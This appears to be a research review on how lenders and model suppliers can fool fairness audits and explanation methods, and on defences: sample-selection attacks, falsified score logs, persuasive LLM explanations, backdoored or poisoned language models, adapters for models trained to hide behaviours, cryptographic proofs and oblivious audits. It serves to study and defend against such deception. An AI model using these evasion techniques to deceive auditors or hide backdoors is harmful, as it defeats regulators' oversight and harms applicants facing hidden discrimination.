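In 46 attacks with samples of 200, the sensitive feature's contribution shrank by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and the marketing data, and about 50% on census data and Communities and Crime. The auditor's statistical tests, which compared only the model's outputs, consistently failed to detect the selection. But in the example above, a regulator who knew how many men in the full data were low earners would notice at once that the sample had none. The main attack hides only one sensitive feature and works only on the interventional version of SHAP.

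Lafargue and colleagues gave the checker much more information. In their scenario, a company sends a chosen sample to an auditor, and a supervisory authority can compare the sample with the full dataset. The company wants to improve a fairness score rather than an explanation, but the authority faces the same problem. The score is the lower of two groups' rates of favourable outcomes divided by the higher, and regulators often require at least 0.8. The table covers four of the seven datasets and shows the highest score for each that passed all seven of the authority's statistical tests.

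| Dataset | True score | Best undetected score, 10% sample | Best undetected score, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank account fraud** | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| **Income** | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| **Adult Income** | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| **Public health coverage** | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

The fraud data were easy to manipulate because only about 1% of the cases were positive, so changing a few of them was enough. The results apply to a company that knows the tests and can try many samples before submitting one. Larger samples left less room for manipulation. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors use larger samples and several different tests, and that they not let the company choose the sample freely.

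### Reassigning the reported scores

A dishonest operator can also falsify the record of what its model decided. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes an attacker who controls only the reporting software and knows each person's gender. The attacker ranks everyone by score. Wherever a woman is directly above a man, the attacker swaps the two people with some probability, such as 25%, but leaves the scores in place. After several passes through the list, many people have someone else's score. The overall distribution of scores doesn't change, so checking it would not expose the swaps.

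On medical records from Bangladesh, a diabetes model gave women positive predictions at 2.40 times the rate for men. Ten passes brought the ratio to 0.99, and the SHAP score for gender fell to effectively zero. But a second fairness measure, which averages the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, went from 0.03 to −0.26. An auditor who calculated both measures would have seen a problem that the ratio alone did not show.

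The attack was less effective for a neural network on German Credit, where women's rate was already 0.90 times men's. Half of the settings lowered the ratio further, to as little as 0.82. This is probably because the swaps only move women down the ranking, a rule that an attacker could easily reverse. If a lender had already sent out its decisions, the altered log would contradict the letters, and the regulator could find out by asking a few applicants what they had received.

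### Rewording the explanation

If a language model writes the explanations, the operator can simply instruct it to be more persuasive. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, 205 participants each saw 40 questions with an AI system's answer and explanation. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. The researchers varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

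The nearly equal trust ratings described at the start of the report, 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, come only from the cases where participants said they relied on the explanation, about 65% of the total. Across all cases, trust was 0.37 points lower for wrong answers. Participants who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling the two apart, rating their trust at 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

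Participants trusted wrong answers more than correct ones in medicine and biology (5.10 against 4.76) and in business (5.07 against 4.56), but much less in politics and history (3.71 against 5.00). The most persuasive explanations cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone, while flattery and expressions of empathy generally worked less well. A dry refusal letter full of credit statistics would fit this pattern.

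The experiment does not show how much the persuasive wording added, because every adversarial explanation came with a wrong answer and every benign one with a correct answer. The participants were also not professional auditors. When the answer was wrong, those with bachelor's or master's degrees lowered their trust about three times as much as those with less formal education, so a trained regulator may well be harder to persuade than a typical loan applicant.

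### What an interested party's explanation can prove

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour will give some other reason, perhaps their shoes. The person he turns away can check that she is wearing those shoes, but not whether he turns away everyone else who wears them.

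A lender that refuses a woman a loan because of her gender can build a second model that ignores gender but also refuses her, and explain that one instead. Such a model always exists, because the lender can build one that refuses anyone with exactly her income and debts and approves everybody else. The explanation fits both her application and the decision, so she has no grounds to reject it. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that a single explanation from a remote service cannot prove the service honest. This holds even if the lender must give a complete explanation that matches the applicant's data. A lender that may give vague or partial reasons can deceive her more easily.

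Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue more broadly that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's decision process is fair. They cite the attack by Slack and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Bordt and colleagues as evidence that LIME and SHAP can conceal discrimination. They also credit Anders and colleagues with proving that no "axiomatic" post-hoc method can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. This claim is broader than the theorem in the previous section, which covers a few gradient-based methods and led Anders and colleagues to propose a defence.

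A regulator who cannot certify that a model is fair may still be able to detect a false explanation. If the lender's model uses gender, there must be at least two possible applications that differ only in gender and get different decisions. Suppose the lender approves the man, refuses the woman, and tells her that it did so because of her income and debts. The man has the same income and debts, so his approval contradicts that explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan show that false explanations of this kind always create at least one such contradiction. Anti-discrimination groups look for these contradictions by sending several people who differ only in skin colour to the same nightclub.

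Finding the contradiction takes many queries. If 2% of matched pairs would expose the lender, 50 randomly chosen pairs have a 64% chance of including at least one, and 150 pairs have a 95% chance. Submitting that many is impractical for an applicant but easy for a regulator with access to the service. However, Le Merrer and Trédan tested the idea with a neural network and the German Credit data, and report that an observer who compares several explanations has a low chance of spotting the lie in practical settings. A regulator who submits matched pairs should do better than customers who compare whatever answers they happen to have.

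The matched applications also have to look real and come from accounts that the lender doesn't associate with the regulator. Otherwise the lender can send the applications to a harmless model, as Slack and colleagues did with artificial inputs. Pairs that differ only in gender will miss a lender that discriminates through something correlated with it, such as occupation. Although one contradiction proves that an explanation was false, 150 consistent answers may only mean that the regulator tried the wrong pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their explanations to search for contradictions, and that researchers develop cryptographic proofs, which the next section covers along with audit protocols.

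## Checking models and explanations from an untrusted supplier

A lender that doubts its supplier may have a trusted earlier copy of the model, or only the suspect weights. A regulator investigating the lender is often allowed only to query the model.

Researchers developed most checks on weights to find ordinary backdoors and other hidden behaviours, which show up in the model's outputs. They have tested few of these checks on models altered to give false explanations while their predictions stay the same. Two exceptions, described earlier, are the tangent-space projection, which needs the weights and clean data, and a 2024 defence against explanation-aware backdoors.

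### Comparison with a trusted copy

The simplest checks concern where a file came from. Besides the hashes described earlier, a digital signature shows who released the file. Lineage tools, such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, use metadata and patterns in the weights to work out which base model the supplied model descends from. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* points out that none of these records shows that the model behaves well.

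If the lender has a trusted copy, it can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for unusual changes. The same paper does this row by row. In one language model with a planted output, only about 0.0002% of the parameters had changed, and the most heavily altered row stood out by 226 standard deviations. But the check can only show that somebody changed the weights, not why. It flagged both a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data, where the maximum was 14.6 standard deviations, and a harmless fine-tuned model, where it was 14.1.

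Comparing explanations would be a more direct test for attacks that falsify them. The lender could run both copies on the same applications and check whether the decisions and explanations changed together. The bank that added a tax feature would fail this test because its explanations changed completely while its decisions stayed the same. An honest update that changed the model's reasoning that much would normally change some decisions too. Smaller differences are weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary retraining can also shift explanations.

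### Models that read weight changes

Introspection adapters, described earlier, make a fine-tuned language model state what it has learned. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that such adapters memorise their training examples. Their adapter was trained on 520 fine-tuned models. After 300 steps, it had trained on each about 18 times and stopped improving.

Their remedy is to make new examples by averaging the weights of two models. If one model flatters users and the other plays down fire risks, the average tends to do some of both, and the adapter learns to report both. On the benchmark of 56 models trained to deny their hidden behaviours, this raised the share of answers that named the behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. The gain was only 0.4 points in the hardest of the four groups of models.

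An adapter works only for the base model it was trained on, but a lender could use it on every fine-tuned version of that model. Most answers would still miss the problem, so the lender would have to ask many times. Boëlle and colleagues tested hidden behaviours, not falsified heatmaps. Critics' objection to the original adapters also applies here, because a supplier who edits the weights directly may be able to evade the adapter.

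General-purpose language models can also read weights to some extent. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pairs of models or adapters as plain text and asked which one in each pair was harmful. GPT-6 Astra could not run code. The last column of the table gives the probability of doing at least as well by guessing.

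| Harmful file | Correct answers | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| **Small language model poisoned throughout training** | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| **Small language model poisoned by later fine-tuning** | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| **Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam** | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| **Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort** | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| **Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning effort** | 17 of 32 | 43% |

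GPT-6 Astra did well on the first task because the poisoned model had learned values for some rare tokens and the clean model had not. It identified those tokens as the trigger, though they probably came from the gibberish that the attack made the model write. It never found a real trigger or described what a harmful adapter did. It did no better than chance on the backdoored adapters, which inserted malicious links or refused to help when the trigger appeared. Of these cases, those adapters are the closest to the supplier's secret approvals for 7,313 pounds. These results may not last long, because the models tested were small and Goworek and colleagues expect programming tools to help. For now, a lender could use such a reading to decide which file to investigate first, but not to conclude that a file is safe.

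### Checks on the suspect file alone

If the supplier manipulated the model before releasing any version of it, the lender has no clean copy to compare it with, but can still search the model file for signs of a backdoor. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* looks for tokens that might be triggers, feeds them to the model, and checks whether the output contains a request for some action, such as opening a program.

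The scanner labelled four of five backdoored files as backdoored. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean files, so a lender that rejected every flagged file would have no model left to use. The researcher refined the scanner's rules using some of these files, so it may do worse on new ones. Its strongest verdict requires a recognisable action in the output, so it would have little evidence for that verdict if a trigger changed only a heatmap.

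The lender can also try to remove the manipulation without finding it first, by pruning weights or units that seem to contribute little. The language model with 0.0002% of its parameters changed still produced its planted output after 1% pruning, but not after 5%. Pruning can backfire when it relies on a falsified explanation. In the bank's manipulated model, gender drives the decisions but has by far the smallest weight, so deleting the smallest weight would remove gender and keep the two large weights that hide it.

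Retraining on clean data would not remove the bank's deception, however long it continued. Each application used in training changes a linear model's weights by a multiple of that application's values. Every application in the bank's data satisfies 0.4 × income − tax = 0, so any sum of these changes satisfies it too. Retraining therefore cannot change the weights' component along the direction (0, 0.4, −1), which is where the bank put its deception.

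Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would remove the false part of the model. Training on the data keeps restoring the weights that matter for real decisions, but not the false part. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.1%, the multiplier of 1,000 falls to about 0.05 after 10,000 steps. This argument is exact only for linear models. For deep networks, it suggests that a lender should retrain with strong weight decay, then recompute the explanations and check whether they change.

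### Proving that an explanation came from the model

A regulator or applicant with only query access can't do any of this. She doesn't even know whether the lender computed her explanation from the model that refused her. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use cryptography to prove that it did, without revealing the weights. Their system produces LIME explanations and works as follows:

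1. The lender publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights and a secret random number. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender cannot find a second set of weights that matches it.
2. An applicant submits her form together with a random number of her own. The lender combines it with one that it committed to earlier, and the result determines which altered copies of her form LIME will use. Neither side can choose the copies, so the lender can't keep redrawing them until the explanation looks harmless.
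3. The lender runs the committed model on every copy and fits LIME's linear model to the outputs.
4. The lender sends the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof convinces the recipient that a calculation on secret data is correct and tells her nothing else about the data.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

Checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. For example, the proof shows only that the supplied linear model's error is within a small margin of the lowest possible, without repeating the search for the best model.

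With 300 altered copies per explanation, the lender needed at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors to produce a proof, and the applicant needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. These times would be acceptable for a loan, but the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units each, with at most about 700 parameters. Rounding the weights for the proof also reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

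LIME explains little when an applicant is so far from the decision boundary that every altered copy of the application gets the same decision. A second version therefore looks for a nearby application with a different decision and explains the model there, which brings the time for each proof to nearly five minutes.

This would stop the lender from explaining a refusal with a second model that ignores gender, or from fitting a flattering rule list to each complainant. But everybody has to see the same commitment, or the lender could give the regulator one model and applicants another.

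Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot help if the committed model is corrupt. Suppose the bank commits to its manipulated weights. LIME would fit a linear model with a small coefficient for gender and very large ones for income and tax. If the explanation lists only the two largest coefficients, gender does not appear. The proof would still be valid, because the bank followed every step correctly using the manipulated weights.

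The attack by Slack and colleagues would also still work in principle, because the lender could commit to the biased model, the harmless one and the detector as a single model. *ExpProof* assumes that the architecture is public, so a regulator might notice the detector, but the lender could train one ordinary network to imitate the combination.

Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof that the weights came from a particular training procedure. A regulator could then require a procedure with no penalty on explanations. The regulator would also have to vet the training data, since a supplier can influence the weights through the data.

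### Proving fairness directly

A regulator who cares mainly about discrimination may not need an explanation. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, prove an upper limit on the gap between two groups' average predictions. They use the committed weights and summary statistics about the population, such as census figures, and never run the model on a dataset. For a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, the limit is:

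gap ≤ L × |w·δ| + 2L × (|w|·Δ)

Here w is the list of weights, and |w| is the list of their absolute values. For each feature, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Δ is the furthest that anyone lies from their own group's average. L is 0.25 for the logistic function, which is the usual way to turn scores into probabilities.

The bank's original model gives gender (1 or −1) a weight of 0.9 and income (0 to 1) a weight of 0.1. If both groups have an average income of 0.5, the limit is 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475. The real gap is about 0.42, so the limit is reasonably close and the bank could not pass this model off as fair.

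With the manipulated weights, the limit rises to about 200, though a gap between probabilities cannot exceed 1. The large weights that make LIME's explanations misleading also make the limit too high for the bank to prove anything useful. Because the method gives an upper limit, it cannot make an unfair model look fair as long as the statistics are correct. But it can fail to show that a fair model is fair, especially if the model is a deep network, because the limit grows from layer to layer.

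FairZK produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. An earlier method that proves individual predictions would need an estimated 343,000 seconds for a network with 62,000 parameters. But FairZK's proof doesn't show why the lender refused a particular woman, so it would complement a proof like ExpProof's.

### Audits that hide their questions

A company can also cheat by falsifying only the answers that a regulator will see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

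Very few false answers may be enough. If an auditor submits applications for 200 men and 200 women, the lender can change two answers to shrink the gap in approval rates by one percentage point.

In an oblivious audit, the lender does not know which answers the auditor reads. The two sides agree on a long list of applications. The lender decides all of them and commits to the answers, and the auditor then retrieves a random sample through private information retrieval. Suppose the list has four applications, with answers 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the second. It sends the numbers 0, 1, 0 and 0 in encrypted form. The lender multiplies each encrypted number by the answer in the same position and adds up the results, without decrypting anything. The total is the second answer, 0, in encrypted form, and only the auditor can decrypt it.

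Each retrieval took about a millisecond with a 128-kilobyte table and under four seconds with an 8-gigabyte one. The method is far more practical than the proofs above because it works with any model and doesn't require the lender to change the model.

For example, a lender might have to falsify 20 of 100 audited answers to look fair. If the auditor hides those 100 in a list of 10,000, the lender must falsify about 2,000, and somebody might later compare any of these with a real decision.

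The share of false answers is still 20%, however. If the auditor plants five applications whose true answers it already knows, and the lender can't recognise them, the chance that at least one exposes the lender is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, with or without the long list. Hiding the questions raises that chance only because the lender can't predict the sample and so has to falsify some extra answers to be reasonably sure of passing.

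Godinot and colleagues calculated how much difference this makes. In one setting, a provider that wants to hide half of a racial gap in the COMPAS records must falsify 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit, and 50 planted queries expose it 68% of the time. In the oblivious audit, it must falsify 156 of 2,778 answers, and the chance of exposure rises to 90%. When one group makes up only 8% of the data, the chance of exposure is 3% even with the hidden sample.

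The improvement may be somewhat overstated. In all seven settings, the number of false answers is roughly the number needed to remove the entire gap instead of half of it. The theorem behind these numbers gives how many falsifications are enough for a cautious provider, but a provider willing to risk failing the audit could use fewer.

The lender also knows the long list and could treat the applications on it better than others, so the list has to resemble its real customers. So far, the method covers yes-or-no decisions. It should work equally well for explanations that the lender computes and commits to in advance, but the paper doesn't test this.

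### Private records and doctored samples

An auditor needs some true answers to compare with the lender's. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) suggest collecting labelled records independently, such as past loans with known outcomes. A lender that changes its answers to look fair will usually make them less accurate, and the auditor can notice the extra errors.

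The auditor has to keep the records secret, because a lender that knows them can choose answers that look both fair and accurate. Even a secret set leaves some room to cheat. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 past loans, half of them to women. An honest model would get 100 wrong, and the auditor tolerates 120. The lender can report 20 correctly refused women as approved, which narrows the gap in approval rates by four percentage points. It can narrow the gap further by reporting wrongly refused women as approved, since that reduces its errors. And if the true outcomes show no gap between the groups, answers that remove the gap look plausible.

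Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested four cases in experiments with up to 5,000 records. The amount of unfairness that a company could hide fell to zero in only one, a model that judges whether a celebrity is smiling. Models do this so accurately that the auditor can allow very few errors. A company could still hide some unfairness in the other three cases, one of which also used celebrity photographs while two predicted employment. Loan repayment is hard to predict, so it probably resembles those three cases more than the smile case.

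When the company supplies the records, an authority can use the statistical tests mentioned earlier to compare the sample with the full dataset. Lafargue and colleagues draw many random samples of the same size and measure how far each is from the full data. They flag a submitted sample if it is further from the full data than 95% of the random ones. In the earlier example, the lender left out low-earning men, who made up half of all men. A random sample of ten men would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of including none of them.

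Different distance measures detect different manipulations. Some attacks alter people's records slightly, which keeps the sample close to the original data by the Wasserstein distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence exposes these attacks because it becomes infinite if the sample contains a record missing from the full data. Since a company can keep drawing samples until one passes, an authority with the full dataset would do better to draw the sample itself, though it still has to trust that the company hasn't doctored the dataset.

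### Whether auditors should receive the weights

A regulator with the weights can choose an explanation method that the company did not prepare for, look for the very large weights that reveal some manipulations, and project explanations onto clean data. It can also test the model on its own computers, so the company cannot see the queries or substitute a model that looks better. A detector for test queries would still work if it were built into the weights, but a dishonest company would have to put it there in advance and leave it in the file as evidence.

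Companies object that their models are trade secrets. ExpProof and FairZK both assume that companies will refuse to share them, and according to research cited by Lafargue and colleagues, full access is unrealistic in many cases. Trade secrecy is a good argument against publishing the weights, but a weaker one against showing them to a regulator bound to secrecy. The weights could still leak, and anyone who stole the regulator's copy could calculate input attacks that would otherwise take thousands of queries.

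The weights also don't show which model the lender uses, but a commitment could help establish this. The lender would publish the commitment and give only the regulator the weights and the secret random number. The regulator would check that these produce the published commitment, then examine the model for manipulation. Applicants would not see the weights, but they would receive proofs that their own decisions and explanations came from the committed model.

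For models too large for such proofs, the regulator could send ordinary-looking applications to the service and compare the answers with those of its own copy. A lender might still cheat on applications the regulator doesn't try. But it would then be running a different model from the one it submitted, which is much easier to prove than that a heatmap is misleading. For decisions as important as credit, this check seems worth the risk of a leak.
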